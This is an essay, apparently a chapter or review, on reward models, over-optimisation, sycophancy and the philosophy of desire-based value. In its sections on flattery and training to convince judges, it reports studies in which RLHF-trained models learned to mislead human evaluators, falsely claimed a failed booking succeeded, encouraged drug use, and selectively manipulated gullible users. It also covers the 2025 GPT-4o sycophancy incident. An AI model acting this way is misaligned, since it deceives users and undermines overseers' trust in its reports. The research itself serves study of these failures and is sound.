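These results don't show that the models misrepresent their annotators, because the website's visitors were different people answering a different question. The visitors ranked things shown in pictures, whereas a reward model scores answers. A person could think highly of the universe and still find "Universe" a dull reply. The disagreements between the models are more informative. All ten did well at predicting which of two full answers people would choose, but they still scored love, freedom and sports bras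 differently.

### Whose opinions score highly

Elle compared seven older reward models, tested in 2024, with the opinions of particular social groups. One source was OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from American opinion surveys with answers from 60 groups. For each question, Elle scored every available answer and converted the scores into shares that add up to 100%, as if the reward model were a population of respondents. The alignment between these shares and a group's answers is the average, over all questions, of

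1 − (distance between the two distributions / largest possible distance)

For answers on a scale, the distance measures how far respondents would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a question has four answers, from "very good" to "very bad", and everyone in a group says "very good" while the reward model's distribution falls entirely on the next answer, the distance is 1 out of a possible 3, so the alignment is 0.67.

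Alignment varied more between reward models than between groups. On PRISM, a collection of scored conversations, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. They aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

The alignment scores may reflect weak preferences in the reward models rather than agreement with these people's opinions. If a reward model gave all four answers the same score, each answer's share would be 25%. The model's alignment would be 0.83 with a group that split 40, 30, 20 and 10%, but only 0.63 with a group that split 70, 20, 10 and 0%. Models with weak preferences can therefore have high alignment scores with the most divided groups, and several such models would rank the groups in much the same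 order.

Elle's tests for stereotypes don't have this problem, because they depend only on which answer scores highest. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing, and the answers name one of them or say that the culprit is unknown. Results varied widely. One model never scored "unknown" highest, while another tended to. The model UltraRM did well on this test but usually scored stereotyped sentences highest on a second one. Elle also added a description of a person from a given group to the prompt to see whether the scores would move towards that group's opinions. The effects were small, and most models matched the groups better without the description.

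### What the pretrained model contributes

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained to predict text. They replace its last layer with one that produces a score, then train it on comparisons. Its scores could therefore reflect the earlier text as well as the annotators' choices. The 2025 token study found only weak evidence of this. Reward models built from the same language model had similar rankings, but most of that similarity disappeared once the study controlled for their leaderboard positions.

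A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), provides much stronger evidence. It used lists of words that psychologists associate with two concerns. Agency covers individual achievement and includes "success" and "freedom", while communion covers relationships and includes "love" and "family". On 27 prompts asking for something good, such as the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked communion words lower. On 27 prompts asking for something bad, such as the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The difference was one of degree. On average, the top ten places in Gemma models included five communion words and no agency words, while those in Llama models included about four communion words and about two agency words.

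The researchers also found the same pattern in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves gave to each word, even in the versions that had only learned to predict text. They then trained new reward models from each starting point, with identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted.

More comparisons reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, and Christian and colleagues estimate that overcoming it took about 100,000 or more. At that point, both still differed from a third family, Qwen. A gap also remained between two published reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their developers had used a technique that preserves features of the starting model. The new reward models were small and the tests used single words, so the size of the effect on ordinary answers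 is uncertain.

The difference in scores therefore can't come from the labels, which were the same. The loss formula trains a network to order the answers in the training data as the labels do. Where the data don't bear on a question, such as whether freedom is greater than love, the network's earlier training can determine the order. Even if two reward models converge with more data, both could still differ from the annotators.

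People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and that text records far more of human life than a set of comparisons does, which may be a reason to welcome this influence. However, Llama and Gemma both learned from enormous collections of human writing and came out with different emphases, so at least one of them must reflect its developer's choice of text and training methods as well as anything people generally value.

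### Length, confidence and agreement

Other researchers have looked for features that raise or lower a score without making an answer better or worse. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led RewardBench 2, the successor to the RewardBench leaderboard, at the time. To test for length bias, they took school mathematics problems and wrote a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded version of the correct answer for each. An unbiased reward model should score the padded answer above the wrong one as often as it does the concise answer.

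The oldest model, DeBERTa, was no better than chance at choosing a concise correct answer over a wrong one, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models were instead more likely to score a wrong answer above a correct one if the correct one was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting when they selected training data to remove the familiar bias towards length.

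Longer answers often contain more information, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that part of the link between length and score reflects real content. Developers who remove the entire link would therefore remove some of what made the answers good. Length is also only one of several features of style that can affect scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists five, including the number of paragraphs.

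Fein and colleagues tested how reward models respond to uncertainty by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When they added it to correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged ones. This could accurately reflect what annotators like, since the workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiments also favoured assertive texts.

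To test whether reward models favor agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model got right when the user suggested no answer. They then added the user's answer to the prompt and measured how often the reward model scored that answer highest.

| Reward model | User's answer is wrong | User's answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters) | 43% | 84% |
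| Skywork (Qwen, 8 billion) | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork (Llama, 8 billion) | 31% | 89% |
| AllenAI (Llama, 8 billion) | 58% | Nearly 100% |

The second column should be 0% and the third 100%. Some failures probably come from sensitivity to any change in the prompt, since even a correct suggestion made DeBERTa less accurate than no suggestion. But this sensitivity can't explain the AllenAI model's results, because it remained almost perfect when the user was right and sided with the user more than half the time when the user was wrong.

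Fein and colleagues could reduce the effects of length and hedging by finding the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponded to each feature and removing it. This failed for agreement, because any change that reduced agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with correct ones or had some other cost. Deferring to users is useful when they are right, and the network doesn't seem to represent the good and bad kinds of deference separately enough for a simple correction. (What happens to chatbots trained on such scores is a further question.)

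These experiments compare scores with correct answers, so they don't show whether the models depart from people's choices. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *BiasReducer*. They took comparisons from Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers, and kept pairs in which the style of the answers conflicted with the vote. On these pairs, five reward models agreed with the voters between 20% and 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Because the researchers chose the pairs for this conflict, the figures don't measure the models' general accuracy, but they do show that most of these models follow style when it conflicts with people's choices.

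Reward models respond to more than style. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of whether answers suit a particular user, found that reward models' preferences mostly stayed the same when the answers were paraphrased. Surface features also help to predict what annotators choose. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave models each answer's length, toxicity and relevance, and whether it was a refusal. Prediction of the choices in Anthropic's dataset improved from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Toxicity and relevance are hardly superficial, but the result suggests that some of a reward model's apparent biases may accurately reflect its annotators' preferences.

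### Can a score be better than its labels?

If pretraining can give a reward model an arbitrary preference for freedom or love, it might also add something valuable. A language model is trained on countless uses of the word "honest" and may represent honesty fairly well before it is trained on any comparisons. Suppose annotators reward honest answers wherever they can easily check them. The reward model might use its existing representation of honesty to fit those labels, and then apply it to the business plan, where 88 of 100 annotators would fall for the flattery. It would then score the frank answer higher than their choices imply, which would be an improvement.

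*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) provides some support for the first part of this story. It studied four language models trained only to predict text. An algorithm labelled moral claims as true or false, starting from a few random labels and revising them until they were consistent and the language model could predict each one from the others. Without any human labels, the algorithm matched the answers in Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements, at least 81% of the time. For three of the four models, training on the algorithm's labels worked slightly better than training on human labels.

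Language models seem to absorb a good deal of ordinary moral judgement from text. But the answers in Norm Bank came from crowdsourced workers, so a high score shows that a model can reproduce common opinion, and a model with better judgement than the workers would lose marks where it disagreed with them. Results were also weaker on questions that required weighing outcomes. One of the smaller models reached only 60% on questions about which of two situations was more pleasant. These experiments also tested moral judgements, which a reward model may or may not use when it scores an answer.

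*Generalization Analogies* (2023) trained a reward model based on an early Llama model with 30 billion parameters and tested it on tasks very different from those it was trained on. It did very well, but further tests showed that it had not learned to judge whether an answer followed the user's instructions. It gave higher scores to accurate answers even when the instructions asked for inaccurate ones, and it also favoured common human misconceptions. The preference for accurate answers might please someone who hopes that reward models will learn to value truth, but the preference for misconceptions suggests that the model had learned features that usually accompany good answers.

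More recent tests measure more directly whether reward models favor agreement with the user. They used only questions that the reward model had already scored correctly, so it had what it needed to identify the right answer. A user's mistaken view still reversed the result in 24% to 63% of cases. A reward model can therefore recognize what is true without basing its score on it. If honest answers in the training data are usually agreeable too, a network can also predict annotators' labels by scoring agreeableness instead of honesty, since pretraining will have given it a good representation of both.

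Liu and colleagues raised one reward model's agreement with voters on the conflicting pairs from 20% to 56% by changing only its last layer. Much of the information needed to predict the votes was therefore already in the network, which had given too much weight to style. But the researchers had to specify in advance which features, such as length and confidence, might deserve less weight, and they based that choice on their own view of what makes an answer good.

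To test the hopeful reading directly, a researcher could take questions on which annotators clearly chose the worse answer, train a reward model on their labels, and check whether it still scored the better answer higher. For the business plan, she could use the accounts to decide which answer was right about the losses. If the dispute were over how much kindness to trade for candour, she would need another way to decide which answer was better before she could tell whether the reward model had improved on its annotators or merely differed from them.

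## What happens when systems are optimised for approval and engagement

A reward model can agree with people about most answers and be a poor guide for training. Training searches for the answers with the highest scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. A more thorough search finds more of both kinds. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies about the failing business plan, and a program sends the user the one with the highest score. If the reward model slightly overrates praise, that reply will probably be full of praise, even if most of the 1,000 contain very little.

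This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### Over-optimising a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the problem grows. Asking people to judge answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' project. They used this "gold" model to pick the better answer in each pair, and trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices. They then optimised language models against the proxies and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

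They optimised using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation.

The gold score, R, followed a simple curve for each method. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the starting model, so that d grows as optimisation moves the model further from where it began. Then

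R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

The starting model has an R of 0. The constant a reflects how fast the early gains come, and b reflects how quickly over-optimisation reduces them. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can calculate how many answers correspond to each point on the curve. The results below use made-up values of 1 for a and 0.25 for b.

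| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

On this curve, the best of 22,000 answers is no better than the best of 6. The real constants depend on factors such as the size of the proxy, but the curve's shape held beyond the data used to choose it. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they later tested it at 60,000.

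Random error in the proxy explains part of the shortfall but not the fall in true quality. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and the two vary equally and follow a normal distribution. Answers that score 2 above the mean will then be only 1 better than the mean on average, but higher scores will still tend to mean better answers. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in that data, and the proxy keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps.

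Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. In these experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like stopping the training early. It gave no better gold score for the same amount of movement, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard for evaluation. It found that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

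To test how much additional comparisons help, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold score that each proxy could reach before over-optimisation set in. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. This formula can't always be distinguished from others that grow almost as slowly, but linear growth fits the data much worse. The accompanying theory implies that a developer with few comparisons should also optimise less, because the safe amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

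All of these experiments measure the gap between a proxy and the judge that supplied its labels. Gao and colleagues point out a second gap, between the labels and what people intend, which their experiment doesn't capture. They also discuss collecting fresh comparisons during training, which should do much more to narrow the first gap than the second.

### Flattery in the preference data

AI researchers use "sycophancy" for a chatbot's habit of seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports it in all five assistants tested. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

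To see whether annotators had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then predicted the annotators' choices from these features and were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features.

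The effect was small, however. No single feature changed the chance of an answer being chosen by more than about 6%. On this evidence, annotators mildly preferred agreement but also preferred truthful answers, so the question is which of these preferences optimisation amplifies.

The results were mixed. When the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy became less common. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to what the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes. Some sycophancy existed before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't have caused all of it. It could have done more to remove it, though, since it selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before the conversation.

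In a further test on 266 misconceptions, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and some couldn't tell which answer was true. The opinions belonged to an imaginary user, so workers who chose the sycophantic answer were rewarding flattery without enjoying having their own opinions confirmed.

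*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models to find the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with further training did so. Most of these further-trained versions gave up firmly held answers as readily as loosely held ones when the user named an alternative. This suggests that sycophancy comes from the later stages of training, but those stages usually include imitating written answers as well as learning from preferences, so the result doesn't show that reward models in particular are the cause.

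### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the earlier version on Monday.

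The update combined several changes, including some to memory and the freshness of the data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards them. The company called this an early assessment and gave no results that separate the effects of the changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

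OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' approval, and later called this the wrong decision.

On the constitutive reading of users' approval, it is hard to say what was wrong with the decision, since the users who tried the new version apparently preferred it. OpenAI's explanation follows the evidential reading. It says the company was responsible for interpreting the feedback correctly, which makes sense only if the feedback is evidence of something. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Someone who thinks value depends on desire could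 fully accept this diagnosis, because it favours people's lasting desires over their passing ones. But OpenAI also noted that its published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, and a company could apply such a rule even to users who never tired of flattery.

### What flattering answers do to users

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts about personal conflicts from an online forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models replied that the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

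In the first of two follow-up experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, people who received the sycophantic version judged themselves more in the right, by about 2 points in the first experiment and 1 point in the second. They were also 28% and 10% less willing, respectively, to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the quality of the answers about 9% higher in both experiments, trusted the chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again.

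A reward model trained on those ratings would favour the sycophantic chatbot. It is a little less certain that this chatbot is the worse one. The experiments compared flattering replies with frank ones rather than with no reply, so some of the difference may come from frank replies making people less sure of themselves. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been at fault. Still, a chatbot that is given only one side of a quarrel has little basis for telling so many people that they did nothing wrong.

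Harm is easier to establish when questions have correct answers. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gave novices a quiz before and after they worked on problems with a chatbot. Novices changed more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones when they used the less sycophantic of two chatbots.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) suggests that warning people about sycophancy may help. In its simulations, users who suspected that a chatbot might be sycophantic were much less likely to spiral into false beliefs. They could detect heavy flattery because the chatbot's answers kept following their own opinions. Sycophancy still harmed them more than errors unrelated to their opinions did. The simulated users updated their beliefs perfectly, but real people may be worse at noticing the pattern, or may notice it and not mind.

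### Training a model to convince its judges

Even annotators who want only the truth may approve wrong answers if training makes those answers more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on tasks for which the researchers knew the right answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers gave 35 experienced readers the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Participants in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

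The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two simplest available tests, which resembled the checks that people tended to write. After each kind of training, people approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was barely more correct.

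| Task and training reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than tossing a coin. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, so they did not seem to be making less effort the second time. Training had made the model better at inventing statistics and keeping its arguments consistent. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the tests people thought to try.

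Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward had caused the deception. The models were small (about 7 billion parameters each), and people with more time might have done better. But the time limits seem long compared with the few seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors spent on each pair of clips.

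In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users instead of annotators' judgements. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another, users wanted encouragement for things like taking drugs, and the model learned to provide it. The model had already had safety training and almost always behaved well at first, but such behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training on the ratings.

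The researchers then made only some of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them and treated everyone else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. When a second AI model removed problematic conversations from the training data, the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation.

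The simulation made this easier than it would be in reality, because the susceptible users came with descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users seldom reveal this. But the result shows why an average rating is poor protection. A chatbot that behaves well with 98 people out of 100 can have excellent ratings, and in the simulation the other two would also have given it a thumbs-up.

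### Engagement and wants that people don't endorse

The annotators in Wen and colleagues' study wanted the right answer and didn't get it. People can also get what they chose, understand it fully, and wish they had chosen something else. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that revealed preference doesn't separate real values from impulse purchases, social pressure and addiction. Its example is a person who wants meaningful connection but ends up scrolling compulsively, which a company then records as engagement.

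In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan mathematically model a platform user as having an impulsive side, which wants whatever is tempting now, and a reflective side, which weighs whether it is worth the time. When the next item is tempting enough, the impulsive side alone decides to take it.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a woman opens an app to read a friend's news, which on reflection she values at 3 units. Each further post subtracts 1 unit, because she would rather be doing something else. If each post has a 50% chance of tempting her into another, she reads two posts per visit on average and gains 2 units. If the platform raises the chance to 70%, she reads 3.3 posts but gains only about 0.7 units. At 80%, she would read five posts and lose 1 unit, so she deletes the app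 if she foresees this.

The platform's figures would keep improving until the day she left. Kleinberg and colleagues show that this can happen even to a platform that sincerely wants to make its users happy, if it can observe only what they do. More engagement isn't always bad, though. The platform could also have kept the woman longer by showing her more news that she was glad to read, and it could not tell from the number of posts she read which had happened.

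Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in 2023 to compare engagement with what people said they wanted. They asked participants about the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for them and about the newest posts from accounts they followed. The ranking showed them more angry posts and more hostility towards their political opponents. Participants slightly preferred its choices overall, but they did not prefer the political posts it chose, and said that these made them feel worse about the other side.

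A chatbot's thumbs-up button raises a problem similar to that of news feeds, because users press it immediately after reading an answer. The man with the business plan would press it when he read the praise, long before he ran out of money.

### Desires that adapt to deprivation

The woman who deletes the app still has a reflective side that objects. In other cases, circumstances have shaped a person's settled wants so thoroughly that no complaint remains. The political theorist Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics advised, because the fox doesn't notice his wants changing.

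Elster also suggested a way to tell such preferences from those formed through experience. Someone who has tried both city and country life and prefers the country will still prefer it when a flat in the city becomes available. If a person's preference changes whenever the options change, it was probably an adjustment to what they could get.

Sen used the problem to argue against measuring well-being by satisfaction. He cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3% of the widows did. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because they belonged to one of the most deprived groups in the society and had learned to expect little, not because they were healthier. Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who worked with Sen, described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had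 no reliable clean water and seemed to feel no anger about it until a government programme told them about their situation and their rights.

A reward model trained on ratings from people used to poor service could score poor service as good enough. For example, patients used to dismissive doctors might be delighted by a medical chatbot's advice that better-treated patients would reject. Ratings from the better-treated patients might correct this, but the developer would need a reason to trust one group's standards over the other's.

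These cases don't prove that value is independent of desire. The widows were reporting on their health, a factual matter that people with low expectations can misreport, and they surely still wanted to be well. A desire theorist can add that the women in Andhra Pradesh wanted clean water once they knew they could have it. But the theorist is then appealing to what people would want in better circumstances. What they wanted at the time, and what they said they wanted, would both have supported leaving things as they were.

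### Desires that the system changes

Poverty shapes people's wants as a side effect. A system trained to satisfy people may have an incentive to shape them, because it can raise its reward either by giving people what they already want or by getting them to want what it can easily supply. The man in Parfit's example does the latter by handing out addictive injections, which create a desire each day that he then satisfies with another injection.

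Micah Carroll, who also co-led the study of simulated users, examined this with colleagues in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Most alignment methods assume that what a person wants stays fixed. The paper models a person whose reward function changes over time, partly in response to what the system does. It shows that methods built on the usual assumption can then reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want.

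Suppose a woman likes jazz, and a music app can give her 5 units of satisfaction a day by playing it. The app could instead spend a month nudging her towards mass-produced background music, which she now rates at 1 unit a day but would then rate at 8. The change is an improvement from 5 to 8 by her later taste and a decline from 5 to 1 by her present taste. Her preferences can't settle whether the change is good for her, because we would first have to decide which of them should count.

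Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment for people whose wants change. Each one either allowed influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that it ruled out influence people would welcome. For instance, a system that judges everything by the woman's present taste could never introduce her to difficult music she would come to love. They also found that planning over a shorter period can reduce the incentive to change people, because the reward for the month of nudging then comes too late to count. This is only a partial remedy, because a system that plans only for the next thumbs-up still has a strong incentive to flatter.

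People often accept influence from teachers and friends but resent it from advertisers, even when all of them change what people want. The difference seems to be whether the influence works by giving reasons and experience or by exploiting a weakness. A reward score doesn't record which of these happened, because a satisfied user looks the same in both cases.

### The charge of paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to interfere with him, partly because he knows his own circumstances better than anyone else does. This is an argument against developers deciding what is good for people, even if people's choices, ratings and settled wants can all mislead. A woman who spends an hour reading gossip may be enjoying a well-earned rest, and calling her choice impulsive can express disapproval while appearing only to describe it.

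Claims about adaptive preferences are open to the same suspicion. The philosopher Uma Narayan objected that writers on the subject often portray women in traditional communities as dupes. Many of these women know what they dislike about a custom, and comply because they would lose more than they gained by defying it. An outsider who discounted their choices would be overruling a sensible decision made by people who lack better options.

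Relying on what people say they want instead of what they do is less presumptuous, but it introduces other errors. People may report the tastes they think they ought to have. Milli and colleagues found that ranking Twitter posts by users' stated preferences would show users less anger and hostility, but possibly also more posts that agreed with what they already believed. People also state a preference when they press a thumbs-up button or rate an answer's quality, and Cheng and colleagues' participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality.

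It is also unclear whether people would see what researchers call sycophancy as a fault. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on sycophancy and objected that it doesn't evaluate how people perceive the behaviour. Some answers that count as sycophantic in a test might seem like ordinary tact to the person who receives them.

These are good reasons for a developer to distrust her own judgement, but they don't give her a neutral alternative. A platform that ranks by engagement already favours its users' impulses over their reflective judgement. Edelman and colleagues make a related point about economists who discard choices made under addiction or other distorting conditions. Preferences don't specify which conditions are distorting, so someone has to decide that on other grounds.

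Departing from what people prefer does not always restrict them. A chatbot that tells a user his business will lose money on every sale leaves him free to start it, and gives him information he needs to choose well. Mill himself thought that warning a man about an unsafe bridge respected his liberty. The charge of paternalism is stronger when a company withdraws an option, as OpenAI did when it removed a version of ChatGPT that its test users had liked. OpenAI responded in part by promising people more control over how ChatGPT behaves, which would let them choose a warmer chatbot and would presumably let some of them choose to be flattered.

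## Appeals to what people would want if better informed

A user who picks a flattering chatbot may not know how the flattery will harm him. Many philosophers who think that value depends on desire therefore hold that something is good for a person if he would want it under better conditions, such as knowing the facts and thinking clearly. On this view, desire still makes things good, but people can want things that are not good for them. A developer who accepts this view can say, without appealing to any good beyond desire, that the 88 annotators chose the worse answer.

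### Brandt, Railton and Lewis

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. For Brandt, the rational desires are those that would survive this process. Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt requires only established facts, whereas other versions of the theory require full information.

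Suppose the user with the failing business plan pictures the loss on each sale whenever he feels proud of the plan. His wish to hear that it is sound would probably fade, because he wanted the praise as confirmation. He might still enjoy a compliment, and Brandt would not object to that. But he would also still want to keep his savings, and that matters more to him, so the frank answer is better for him.

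Vivid repetition can also weaken a desire that has nothing wrong with it. A medical student who pictures the process of digestion before every meal may lose her appetite without learning any reason not to eat. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes Brandt's reply to such cases, which was that a desire is irrational only so far as the repetition would *actually* diminish it. The book objects that this is no restriction, since the effect of a treatment nobody has carried out is still hypothetical. Brandt's reply doesn't help the student either, because her appetite really would diminish.

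In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) uses an adviser instead. He imagines a person, A, and a version of him, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and reasons faultlessly about means and ends. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's position.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, even knowing how unpleasant Lonnie will find them. Another traveller, Tad, has the same illness but wants clear liquids, drinks them and recovers. Railton says that Tad does better because his wants match his interests. Believing that they matched wouldn't have been enough, since Lonnie could have believed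 the same about the milk.

Railton asks what A+ would advise because A+ may want quite different things for himself. A fully informed version of the business owner does not need the frank answer, since he already knows that the plan will fail, but he would still want his actual self to read it. He also knows how his actual self takes criticism. If a blunt reply would make the owner close the chat and open the shop, his informed self might prefer a gentler reply with the same figures.

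The third theory comes from *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999), a reprint of the 1989 paper in which Lewis defended the definition that Moore had attacked. Lewis holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For him, to value a thing is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we have the fullest imaginative acquaintance with it. The business owner would have to imagine, accurately and in detail, life as someone who seeks praise and life as someone who seeks good advice. He might still crave praise but want to be rid of the craving, in which case he would desire praise without valuing it.

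Lewis's theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but he admits that it "comes too close for comfort".

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the same idea to all of humanity. He proposed that a very powerful AI system should predict what people would want under better conditions and act where those wishes agree.

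- "If we knew more" corrects mistakes of fact. LessWrong illustrates it with Fred, who is after a diamond and asks for the wrong box. A Fred who knew where the diamond was would ask for box B. The business owner would know what each sale costs him.
- "Thought faster" covers conclusions that people have the facts for but haven't drawn. If the owner had typed in both his price and his costs, he only needed to subtract.
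- "Were more the people we wished we were" uses people's desires about their own desires, as Lewis does. If the owner wishes he took criticism well, the prediction is about a version of him who does.
- "Had grown up farther together" lets people influence one another, so that the system doesn't extrapolate each of them alone. The owner might have spent years among people who had run shops, and with the relatives who are lending him money.
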